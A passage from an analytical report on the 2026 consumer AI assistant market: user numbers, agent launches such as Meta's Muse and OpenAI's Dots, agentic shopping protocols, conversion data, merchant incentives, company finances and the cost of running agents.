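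In October, Pichai put Gemini's users at 1 billion. SimpleTiger's *The AI Search Report* (2026) lists 950 million monthly users in September, but it is a weaker source because it is a marketing company's compilation. Claude had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. Monthly counts include people who opened the app only once that month, so ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is larger than it appears from these figures.

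Gemini has been catching up, however. Fortune (2026) reported estimates from the data company Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% between January 2025 and early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users over roughly the same period, so it lost share because its rivals grew faster.

In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or 3.7 per user per day. Evans reported that 80% of users sent at most about 2.7 a day. The average is higher because a minority use ChatGPT much more than the rest. If the average was 3.7 all year, the most active fifth of users must have averaged at least 7 messages a day and sent at least about 40% of the total.

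Fry also said that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). Alphabet has put Google's volume at roughly 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. A fifth of that is about 2.7 billion a day, or 2.3 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. If about half of all messages are search-like, the same share as "Asking" messages in 2025, the average user sent roughly four to five messages a day in late 2026. If only information-seeking messages count, about a fifth of the total, the average was about 11, three times as many as in 2025. The lower estimate seems more likely, because OpenAI counts every question that sends ChatGPT to the web, whatever its topic.

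Either way, the typical user sends fewer messages than the average, so Evans still seems right that most use is light. He also notes that OpenAI publishes weekly rather than daily users, and that among American teenagers, using ChatGPT a few times a week or less is more common than using it several times a day. But his conclusion that 80% of users open ChatGPT only a couple of times a week doesn't follow, because someone who sends 900 messages a year could be asking two or three questions every day.

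Individual users are also sending more messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who had joined by early 2023 sent fewer messages later that year, but by 2025 the group was sending more than ever. The total includes people who later left, so light users dropping out can't explain the increase, and those who remained must have been sending many more messages.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people bring new kinds of tasks to ChatGPT. OpenAI followed a sample of accounts created since October 2025 and sorted their messages into 53 categories. After six months, users were sending 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, and they had tried twice as many kinds of task.

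The second result is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI counted every kind of task a user had ever tried, so the number could never fall. Someone who made one picture in November and never made another would still count as using ChatGPT more broadly in May. OpenAI could instead report how many kinds of task people do in their first month and in their sixth.

Message counts will become a poorer measure of depth as agents improve, because a single request to an agent can start an hour's work, while ten messages about a skin rash may take five minutes. Voice use may matter more for the competition with Siri. Fry told Big Technology that 250 million people a week, about a fifth of ChatGPT's users, talk or dictate to it, according to ClawBeat's summary of the interview, *OpenAI* (2026).

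### The consumer launches of 2026

OpenAI released its rebuilt ChatGPT in July, the first of the year's big consumer releases. Siegler called it "a mess" and thought it looked a lot like Claude's desktop app and was much harder to use than OpenAI's earlier products. But by the end of September ChatGPT had 300 million more weekly users than in February, so any damage to its popularity was too small to stop its growth. People may have kept using it for the same simple questions and ignored the new tools.

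Meta released Muse on September 8 as a separate app that can send emails and book travel. Two weeks later it passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, according to *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* (Revell, 2026). *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Muse had 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users by October 1. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA.

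A download shows curiosity, and setting up an account takes a little more commitment, but both totals include people who have since stopped using the app. The weekly count of 3 million is 60% of 5 million, but it is weak evidence that people keep using the app. Muse was only three weeks old, so many of those users had probably installed it within the past few days.

Sensor Tower estimated that Muse's seven-day retention in the United States was 30%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). If 30% of the 10.2 million Americans who downloaded Muse kept using it, it would have about 3 million regular users there. ChatGPT has 400 times as many worldwide. A week is a short time to judge an agent, because someone who used Muse to book a vacation may not need it again for months. But if people use it only for occasional travel, they must begin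 most of their errands elsewhere.

Meta also promoted Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's own advertising spending in September and 39% in the first weeks of October. Early adoption of Muse, like that of Qwen under Alibaba's subsidies, is therefore a poor guide to what people will do once the promotion ends, though it shows how quickly an incumbent can put a new assistant in front of millions of people.

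Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, was also available by the end of September. Fortune reported in November that Musk had since called its costs unsustainably high.

OpenAI introduced Dots on September 29. Meta offered Muse to the general public, while OpenAI began with its most expensive plans, whose subscribers were mostly developers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot asks permission before it changes a password, permanently deletes data or installs software, and that users can add their own rules. OpenAI initially left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, possibly because of their privacy laws.

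Altman called tasks like booking plane tickets "trivial" and said OpenAI wanted to be more ambitious. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, found this confusing because OpenAI gave Dots cute faces but presented them mostly as help with office work. He thought Meta's Muse was aimed more clearly at consumers, and he had booked a flight with it. If he is right, Meta is closer than OpenAI to building a consumer super app, even though ChatGPT has far more users than Muse.

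On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to the European countries it had left out, having waited largely because of the cost of inference. Fry had said a month earlier that Dots needed a breakthrough in efficiency before OpenAI could offer them to most people. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI now sends many of Dots' tasks to cheaper models, one of which costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday errands.

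At most about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users can have a Dot, because the rest don't pay. The true share is lower, because some paying users are on Go, a cheaper plan that doesn't include Dots. Most of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users therefore use a chatbot. To turn ChatGPT into a super app, OpenAI would have to make agents cheap enough to give away, or persuade many more people to subscribe.

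### Whether people search Google less

Chatterji and colleagues describe information seeking on ChatGPT as a very close substitute for web search. They based this on the content of messages and did not measure whether users searched Google less. The Bocconi study measured search use and found that conventional searches fell 5% to 9% after people got web search in ChatGPT, though another comparison found no clear effect.

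*Five Percent*, by the marketing firm Graphite, found no downward trend in total visits to Google or to search engines in general. Graphite concluded that people are searching more in total, so ChatGPT can grow without Google shrinking. This is consistent with the Bocconi result. If half of Google's users searched 5% less, its total would fall by only 2.5%, which a small increase in everyone else's searches could offset.

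People may also be using Google differently. Google's AI Mode has more than 1 billion users, according to SimpleTiger, and someone who uses it instead of ChatGPT still counts as a visitor to Google. Steady visits are therefore good evidence that Google has kept its role as a gateway so far, but not that people still search the same way or click on as many ads.

Google rarely publishes its number of searches, so outsiders can't track the total from month to month. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two companies' figures. Someone comparing hotels might ask ChatGPT one question instead of doing four Google searches. Three follow-up questions to ChatGPT might also replace a single Google search if the first result would have answered them all. ChatGPT may also look things up for requests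 that nobody would have typed into a search engine.

Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, points out that Google's lead is much larger in traffic data. Ahrefs, which sells software to search marketers, estimated from 2025 figures that ChatGPT had 12% of Google's search volume but that Google sent 190 times as many visitors to other websites. Traffic from ChatGPT is a poor measure of how much people use it, because they can often get what they want without leaving the chat. According to Graphite, 83% of AI use takes place in mobile apps, which counts of website visits miss. The rise from Ahrefs's 12% to OpenAI's figure of about 20% may be partly real, but the two companies used different methods, so it isn't a reliable growth rate.

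Google's income depends more on the kind of searches it gets than on the number. When a student asks ChatGPT instead of Google about the causes of the First World War, Google probably loses little, because it had few ads to sell on that search. It loses much more when someone asks ChatGPT to recommend car insurance. By OpenAI's count, only about one message in fifty concerned products to buy, so ChatGPT could take many of Google's searches before it took a similar share of the valuable ones. If Bain's higher figure is closer to the truth, Google's income is at greater risk.

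There is less evidence on whether assistants make people open fewer apps. PYMNTS cites a Sensor Tower finding that American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT the following month. Most seem to have kept using ChatGPT alongside Claude. Using several assistants makes it harder for any one of them to become a super app. To learn whether assistants reduce the use of incumbents' apps, Sensor Tower would have to compare the time people spend on Amazon or a travel app before and after they install an agent such as Muse.

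### What people say and what they do

Surveys of AI use should be read with some caution. PYMNTS reports that 54% of American adults were using AI in January 2026, ten percentage points more than a month earlier. That would mean more than 25 million people started using AI in one month, so some of the jump probably came from the sample or how the question was asked.

Online writing about AI can be even more misleading. Chatterji and colleagues mention an analysis of posts and articles that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. In their own data, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play. People may be more likely to write about an emotional conversation than about a cooking question.

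OpenAI's survey for LifeVal is much better evidence of which chores people dislike than of what they will pay to be rid of them. The values people gave came to about $6,400 a year each, but a $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, and more than nine in ten ChatGPT users worldwide pay nothing. Survey respondents and ChatGPT users aren't directly comparable, since many users live in poorer countries and the free version is good enough for a lot of what people want.

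The survey also did not measure trust, since it asked about a perfect assistant. People who value help with their bills at $500 a year might still refuse to give a real agent access to their bank account. A useful survey would ask separately whether people would let an agent read their email, choose a product, or pay without asking first. It would also name the company, since someone might trust Apple but not Meta with their email.

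The response to Muse shows why even those answers might not predict behavior. Siegler writes that many people refuse to trust Meta because of its past conduct, and Fortune reported a heated backlash against Muse the same week it topped the App Store. Some critics may never have installed it, but others may have tried it despite disliking the idea. Radochia let Muse go through his email but did not let it book a hotel.

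Meta and OpenAI could measure this kind of partial trust directly, because they know how many users have connected an email account or a payment card and how often people approve a purchase the agent proposes. The most informative measure would be how many users let an agent pay without asking and continue to do so after its first mistake.

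## Sales records

Records from shops and payment companies are a better test of trust in AI assistants than surveys because they show what people buy. They also show whether an assistant completed the purchase or only sent the shopper to a store. OpenAI has wanted ChatGPT to handle the whole purchase, and it began by inviting other companies to take part.

### Plugins, GPTs and apps

OpenAI announced plugins in March 2023. To make one, a company gave ChatGPT a file describing its service and the requests its computers would accept. When a question seemed to call for the service, ChatGPT sent a request and used the reply in its answer. Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable and Shopify were among the first to join, and about a thousand plugins followed. But only paying subscribers could use plugins, and they had to choose up to three from a list before starting a conversation. Within a few months,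 Altman reportedly told developers that most plugins had not found a market, because companies would rather add ChatGPT to their own apps than offer those apps inside ChatGPT. OpenAI shut down plugins in April 2024.

OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024. A GPT was a version of ChatGPT that someone had customized by writing instructions, adding files or connecting an outside service. GPTs were easy to make, and people had made more than 3 million before the store opened, but that count doesn't measure how many people used them. Most were closer to saved instructions than to WeChat's mini programs, because no business ran them.

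The apps that OpenAI introduced in October 2025 are more like mini programs. Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026) explains how they work. A company runs a server that lists what its app can do, such as searching for hotels or booking a room. ChatGPT reads the list, picks the action that fits the conversation and shows the result, sometimes in a small interactive panel. The connection uses Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. By default, OpenAI's developer tools make ChatGPT ask for approval before it takes a step that is hard to undo, such as booking a room.

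Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow had apps at the launch, and OpenAI said DoorDash, OpenTable, Target and Uber would follow, according to Stratechery. Expedia and OpenTable had earlier offered plugins. Large companies have the resources to join each new attempt, so a long list of partners is weak evidence that customers use the apps.

### Instant Checkout

In September 2025 OpenAI also introduced Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy a product without leaving the chat. For example, a shopper might ask for a handmade mug under $40. If a mug's seller took part in Instant Checkout, ChatGPT showed a button to buy it, and the shopper confirmed the address, delivery and card. ChatGPT then sent the order to the seller through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI had written with the payment company Stripe. Stripe issued a token that let the seller take the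 payment, and the seller shipped the mug and handled any return.

OpenAI charged sellers a small fee and shoppers nothing extra. According to Tech Times, OpenAI said the service did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. Etsy's sellers came first, and more than a million Shopify merchants were supposed to follow. Walmart (2025) announced in October that its customers would soon be able to "simply chat and buy".

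This came closest to a super app of all OpenAI's releases, because it kept the user in ChatGPT from the first request to payment. Thompson wondered at the time how many of the people who saw a product would buy it.

Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI shopping products, told Wired in March 2026 that the conversion rate was three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for those that required clicking through to Walmart's website. PPC Land calls this one of the first hard figures from a major retailer.

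But Danker's figures don't come from an experiment. The products that shoppers could buy in the chat may have differed from the others. People who click through to Walmart have also already shown some interest, so if Walmart counted only them on its site but everyone who saw a product in the chat, the comparison would make the chat look worse than it was. Walmart also had reasons to prefer sales on its own site. OpenAI could have settled the question by showing users the same products with either a button for buying in the chat or a link to Walmart, assigned at random.

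Few sellers joined Instant Checkout. Only about 30 Shopify merchants had reportedly finished connecting to it by the time it ended. Shoppers who can buy only some of the suggested products in the chat have less reason to make a habit of buying there. Instant Checkout may therefore have failed partly because it had too few sellers, and its record doesn't prove that people will never pay inside a chat.

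In March 2026 OpenAI began to phase out its own checkout in ChatGPT in favor of checkouts run by merchants, according to The Paypers. Walmart put its shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Users sign in to their Walmart account, their ChatGPT and Walmart carts sync, and they pay in Walmart's system. Walmart planned the same for Google's Gemini and was talking to Anthropic about Claude. Sephora's ChatGPT app includes its loyalty program and will add payment later, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Merchants can also send OpenAI lists of their products and promotions so that ChatGPT covers more of what they sell, according to Payments Dive.

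With this change, OpenAI gave up the part of WeChat's model that Tencent had worked hardest to build. ChatGPT can still influence where people shop, but Walmart controls the customer's account and the payment. Walmart's behavior also fits Evans's expectation that a company willing to join one assistant will join them all.

In January 2026, Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a rival to OpenAI's protocol. Companies including Shopify, Etsy, Target and Walmart helped develop it. A store publishes a list of the functions it supports, such as checkout, discounts or order tracking. An assistant reads the list and uses those functions, while the store remains the seller. OpenAI's protocol began with checkout, but Google's also covers finding a product and getting help after the sale. Fortune (2026) reported that people would be able to buy Walmart's goods in Gemini, though not fresh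 or frozen food at first.

### How many orders agents place

Payment companies saw little business from AI assistants in the first half of 2026. In June, an executive at the payment company Adyen said the industry was barely above zero, according to PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026).

Orders placed by AI agents then grew quickly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that around Black Friday, agents placed 197 times as many orders with Forter's merchants as in the 2025 holiday season, and 16 times as many as in early September. It counts purchases that an agent completed from finding the product to paying for it. Forter sees these orders because it sells fraud protection to online merchants, but it also has an interest in persuading them that agents matter.

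The table covers November 23 to 29.

| Agent | Share of agents' orders | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | Operates the store's pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | Operates the store's pages |
| ChatGPT | 18% | OpenAI's protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | Operates the store's pages |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2% | Operates the store's pages |
| Google | 2% | Google's protocol |

A huge audience has not been enough to get people to buy through an assistant. Google's figure was only 2%, even though Gemini has a billion users, and Muse placed nearly three times as many orders as ChatGPT with roughly a hundredth as many users. People who install Muse presumably want an agent to run errands, while most people open ChatGPT for something else. Muse can also buy from any store whose website it can operate, whereas ChatGPT's protocol works only with stores that have adopted it.

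The share of agents' orders that went through protocols fell from 85% in early September to 20% in late November. Total orders grew so much that protocol orders probably still rose about fourfold, but orders through stores' own pages rose more than eightyfold. ChatGPT's share of protocol orders shows that OpenAI's protocol has remained in use after Instant Checkout ended.

Orders placed by agents averaged $218 during the holiday season, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Travel raises the average, at $509 an order over the previous three months, but physical goods averaged $249. People are evidently willing to let agents make some fairly expensive purchases, which is surprising given how often agents fail in tests.

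These sales are still a tiny part of online shopping. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), citing Forter, puts agents' share at 0.4% of orders and 0.2% of spending. But by Forter's figures, agents also spend more than twice as much per order, which would make their share of spending about 0.9%. The figures probably cover different periods or merchants.

*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a share 25 times smaller, one order in 6,150, or about 0.016%. Some of that gap may exist because an agent that clicks through a store's pages like a person is hard to recognize. Both estimates are below half a percent, while more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose.

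Agents' share of orders could grow quickly. If their orders increased sixteenfold again while other orders stayed the same, their share would rise from 0.4% to about 6%. But much of the growth came from the launch of Muse, which Forter first detected in late September, and that was a one-time event. February sales would be a better guide to the trend because there would be no holiday rush and less advertising from Meta.

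### Shoppers who arrive from ChatGPT

Since August 2024, ChatGPT has also given people links to shops. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) covers the first year of visits from these links to 973 shopping and other commercial websites with combined sales of $20 billion. Grips Intelligence, a market research company that employs Kaiser, supplied the data from the sites' Google Analytics accounts. ChatGPT's links led to about 50,000 purchases, compared with 164 million from other sources.

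At the end of that year, ChatGPT accounted for less than 0.2% of visits, and Google's unpaid search results accounted for about 200 times as many. Kaiser and Schulze estimated how likely a visit was to end in a purchase, adjusting for the website, device type and month. The sales per visit in the table are simple averages from their totals for February to August 2025.

| Source of the visit | Sales per visit | Odds of a purchase compared with ChatGPT |
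|---|---|---|
| Paid social media | $0.43 | 53% lower |
| ChatGPT | $1.47 | – |
| Unpaid search | $1.82 | 13% higher |
| Paid search | $2.09 | 45% higher |
| Affiliates (sites paid to refer buyers) | $3.59 | 86% higher |

The gap between ChatGPT and unpaid search was small, and it disappeared in several of the researchers' checks. ChatGPT had a higher conversion rate than unpaid search on sites that sell complicated things, such as vehicles and financial services. This fits Forter's finding that agents' orders are larger than average.

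By the study's totals, ChatGPT's conversion rate rose from 0.76% in the first six months of the year to 1.14% in the last three, while its average order fell from $152 to $136. In three of Kaiser and Schulze's four projections, ChatGPT would still trail unpaid search a year later.

### Why Adobe and Salesforce report much larger effects

Adobe, which measures visits to American retail sites, reports a much more favorable trend. Early in 2025, it found that visits from AI services were 9% less likely than other visits to end in a purchase. They were 17% more likely to do so on Cyber Monday 2025 and 72% more likely on Cyber Monday 2026, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Revenue per visit was also about twice as high for visits from AI services as for other visits.

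Timing probably explains much of the disagreement, because Adobe's own result was negative when Kaiser and Schulze were collecting their data. Assistants have since improved, and people may have learned to use them better.

The samples differ too. Adobe's figures cover one day of heavy discounts in the United States, when people spent the most on electronics. Many people research electronics before buying, and AI services may be especially helpful with that research. Kaiser and Schulze covered a year of visits from around the world, including visits to sites for news and business services.

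Kaiser and Schulze also compared visits to the same website. If Adobe's figures are simple averages, they could partly reflect which shops AI services send people to. Sending people to a shop where many visitors buy would raise the conversion rate of AI traffic, even if those people were no more likely to buy than the shop's other visitors.

People who shop with AI may be bigger spenders anyway. PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that heavy AI shoppers expected to spend 46% more than average. If they would have spent as much after a Google search, the AI service didn't cause the extra sales.

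Kaiser and Schulze's data credit each sale to the last link that brought the shopper to the site. If someone spends an hour choosing an espresso machine with ChatGPT, then finds the shop through Google the next day and buys the machine there, Google gets all the credit. ChatGPT can also get too much credit, for example when an advertisement persuades someone to buy a machine and they use ChatGPT only to find the shop. Kaiser and Schulze think this method understates ChatGPT's contribution overall, which seems right given how many people use it for advice.

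Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, uses a far broader measure. It expected AI and agents to influence $75.8 billion of sales worldwide in the week up to Cyber Monday 2026, or 21% of all online sales, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). That was 13% more than in 2025. The $75.8 billion appears to include sales influenced by recommendations and shopping agents on retailers' own sites, so most of it may not involve ChatGPT or Muse.

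Before the event, Salesforce said that sales at brands with their own shopping agents were growing seven times as fast as at those without. Afterward, it reported that one in five shoppers had started with AI and that brands with their own agents had increased sales 69% faster than traditional retailers (The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026)). Salesforce sells such agents, and successful retailers are more likely to buy them, so neither growth figure measures how much an agent adds to sales.

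Growth in visits from AI has slowed. Adobe's figures imply that these visits rose nearly eightfold between Cyber Monday 2024 and 2025, but less than doubled over the following year. The share of online revenue that Adobe credits to paid search rose by 5%, to 31.5%, so retailers still got much of their online sales from search advertising.

### An assistant's share of a shop's sales

An assistant's sales at a shop are the number of visits it sends, times the conversion rate, times the average basket value. The table shows this calculation for a shop with a million visits a month. The first column uses Kaiser and Schulze's averages for February to August 2025. The second assumes that assistants send 0.5% of visits, about seven times the share in the first column, and that those visits do as well as Adobe found on Cyber Monday 2026.

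| | Early 2025 | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from assistants | 690 | 5,000 |
| Conversion rate | 1.07% | 2.65% |
| Orders | 7 | 133 |
| Average basket | $137 | $146 |
| Sales from assistants | $1,000 | $19,400 |
| Share of the shop's sales | 0.05% | 1.0% |

The 0.5% share of visits is a guess, and assistants' share of sales rises almost in proportion to it. If assistants sent 5% of visits, with the same sales per visit, they would bring in nearly 10% of sales.

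The optimistic case is small compared with Amazon's revenue. Americans spent $48.6 billion online in the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, according to Adobe, and 1% of that is $486 million. Outside its cloud business, Amazon took in about $1.7 billion a day between July and September, or $486 million roughly every seven hours. The comparison is inexact because Amazon's revenue is worldwide and, for sales by independent sellers, includes only Amazon's fees rather than the full price.

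Amazon would not necessarily lose the $486 million. If someone who used to find running shoes through Google now finds them through ChatGPT, they may still buy from the same shop, and only Google would lose business. To measure the effect on Amazon, OpenAI could stop showing shopping links to a random group of users, and a company with access to card records could check whether those users spent more on Amazon as a result.

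### Why merchants join or hold back

For a shop, an assistant can bring in new customers or come between it and the ones it already has. Suppose a grocer makes $5 on the goods in an average order and another $4 from advertisements on its own site. An order through an assistant brings in no advertising revenue and costs the grocer a $2 fee, which leaves $3. If a share d of these orders would have come through the grocer's own site anyway, joining changes its profit on each by an average of

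3 − 9d

dollars. The grocer gains only if fewer than a third of the orders would have come anyway. A shop without advertising revenue would gain as long as the share was below 60%, so Etsy's sellers have less reason to hold back than Walmart or Instacart.

The pressure to join that Balfour described lowers d, the share of ChatGPT orders that the grocer would have received without joining. That share falls once competitors are in ChatGPT, so a grocer that was right to stay out at first may have to join later.

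According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Danker thinks Sparky brings Walmart "additive" sales through ChatGPT. If so, d is low. Walmart could check this by offering Sparky in ChatGPT to a random subset of its account holders and comparing their total spending at Walmart with that of the rest.

Customer data give Walmart another reason to prefer its new arrangement. Under Instant Checkout, a seller received the information it needed to fill an order, but the shopper's conversation leading to the order took place with OpenAI. When a shopper signs in and talks to Sparky, Walmart can connect the request to earlier purchases and learn what the shopper considered but didn't buy. Walmart says it wants retailers to "maintain control of their experiences" as they connect to AI platforms.

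The assistant's maker can largely leave the cost of returns to the shop. If Muse orders shoes in the wrong size, the shop may have to pay for the shipping and resell them, although Meta's software made the mistake. The shop may not know that an agent placed the order. Rothschild and colleagues expect most companies to limit agents to giving advice until it is clear who is responsible for such mistakes.

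Shops that sell the same goods as others also have to worry about becoming interchangeable. A Nike shoe is the same whether it comes from Nike, Zappos or REI, so an assistant can choose among them on price and delivery or simply name one of them first. Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Agentic Share-of-Search*, proposes a way for retailers to track how often assistants name them. A mention in position k of an answer counts as

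1 / log₂(k + 1)

so the first mention counts as 1, the second as 0.63 and the third as 0.5. If an answer names Zappos, REI and Nike in that order, Zappos gets 47% of the total, REI 30% and Nike 23%. These weights are an assumption about how much attention each position gets, not a measurement of what people buy, and the system is a prototype. But they show what a retailer would be competing for. A shop that now pays Google to appear at the top of its results might one day pay OpenAI for the same thing.

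Muse can buy from many shops before they have agreed to anything, so their decision now is whether to let it in or try to keep it out, as Amazon does with many outside agents. Forter advises merchants not to block every automated visitor, since some now come to buy. A shop that lets Muse in keeps its own checkout and pays Meta no fee for using a protocol, but any advertisements on its pages reach software instead of a person.

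## Company accounts

Most people use Muse for free, and Meta can pay for it with money from its advertising business. OpenAI has no older business to fund ChatGPT, so it would need money from users, business customers or investors to run errands for all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI is private, so its figures come from journalists' reports of what it tells investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue for July to September was $10 billion, up from $6.7 billion the previous quarter. The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, compared with $2.51 the quarter before.

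The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of stock for employees, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that stock, the loss was about $13.5 billion. Cash use is a separate measure because a company can pay for something before or after it records the cost. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned.

OpenAI gets about half of its revenue from business customers and half from consumers, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), although its president, Greg Brockman, has put the business share at more than half. Business revenue doubled in the quarter. If it reached about $5 billion, business customers accounted for roughly $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase in total revenue, and consumer revenue grew by only about a fifth.

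Nearly all of the consumer half comes from subscriptions. In August, advertising was earning about $250 million a quarter. The other $4.75 billion or so works out to about $16 a month from each of the 100 million paying users. About eleven in twelve weekly users pay nothing.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million. Its revenue is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some. Anthropic's results suggest that an independent AI company can come close to breaking even, but they are weak evidence that it could afford a free assistant for a billion people, because Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

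### What the incumbents can spend

Meta's operating profit was $13.0 billion, or $22.9 billion before a charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, Xinhua reports. Before that charge, Meta could have absorbed a loss as large as OpenAI's and still made about $12 billion. Amazon's shops and their advertising made $10.3 billion, which would not have covered such a loss, but Amazon also has its cloud business.

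Apple made about $70 billion from Services in the nine months to June, or $23 billion a quarter, after direct costs but before overheads such as research. Google's search revenue was $63.4 billion in the third quarter, more than six times OpenAI's total revenue.

Much of this money already has another use. Meta spent $34.9 billion on data centers and other long-term investments in the quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $2.1 billion. Meta would have to borrow or cut other spending to fund a much larger assistant. But it already has a profitable advertising business to reassure lenders, while OpenAI's investors are relying on future profits.

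### Why an agent costs more than a chat

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers pay for each one. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in September, it charged $2 per million tokens the model read and $10 per million it wrote (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At those prices, a 500-token answer to a question costs 0.7 cents if the question and the conversation before it total 1,000 tokens.

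An agent works in steps. Before each one, the model reads the user's instructions, a record of what it has done so far and the page in front of it. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to this record. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 6,000 at the third, so over n steps it reads

2,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. For an errand of 40 steps, that is 1.64 million tokens, which cost $3.28, or more than 450 times as much as the chat. An errand of 80 steps would cost $12.96, almost four times as much for twice the length. Actual costs can be much lower, because AI companies can store text the model has already read and charge less for using it again, and an agent can shorten its record as it goes.

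Agents also work between messages from their users. Radochia's agents searched eBay for him several times a day. If each search cost 10 cents and an agent ran four a day, the searches would cost $12 a month, even if the owner sent only one message.

In November, Adam Fry of OpenAI described Dots as "on the compute heavy side" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). OpenAI has to pay for each Dot's cloud computer as well as the model. Zuckerberg has also called Muse costly to run, and Meta expects to make it ten times more efficient within a year.

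Charging for an agent doesn't necessarily cover the cost of running it, because heavier use raises that cost without users necessarily paying more. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in October, twice as many as in September. A user then complained that his allowance had run out four days early, and Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue".

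A bundle that is expensive to run is hard to sell at a flat price, and OpenAI has moved partway toward charging by use. Its Pro plans included one Dot at launch, and it plans to sell additional ones. In September it also introduced a $500 monthly plan and reduced the usage included in its $200 plan, Forlini reported.

### Falling prices and rising bills

AI models are getting cheaper to use. Franzen reports that GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna cost developers at most half as much as the models they replaced and did better on benchmarks. If the cost of an errand fell by 90% in a year, as Meta hopes Muse's will, an errand that costs $3 today would cost 30 cents.

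OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday errands. OpenAI also reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models do better on demanding tasks while writing fewer tokens.

Some of the saving may come from models doing less reasoning. In the blog post *OpenAI may be in cost control mode*, micjm (2026) compared models on the same work tasks and found that the two GPT-6.2 models used unusually few reasoning tokens. He also writes that many people disliked the release. His tests don't cover consumer errands, so OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing GPT-6.2 Sol's LifeVal score alongside its cost.

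Total costs can rise even while prices fall this fast. A given level of ability gets cheaper, but companies often switch to a stronger model instead of saving the money. GPT-6 Astra, for example, cost about twice as much per LifeVal errand as GPT-5.6. People also use agents more as they improve, which Musk says is happening with Grok Bot. If OpenAI moved its free users from short chats to errands that each cost hundreds of times as much, a tenfold fall in prices would not offset the increase.

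Computing may also become more expensive. Musk told analysts that customers who rent SpaceX's data centers were renewing at higher prices. SpaceX therefore gives up more rent for every hour of computing it uses for Grok Bot. Google and Amazon face a similar trade-off, because they could sell their cloud customers the computing that a free assistant uses.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Altman had once called ads a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). They appear to users of the free version and of Go, the cheap subscription. According to 杨 (2026), in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*, OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and promises that advertisers can't influence those answers or read private chats.

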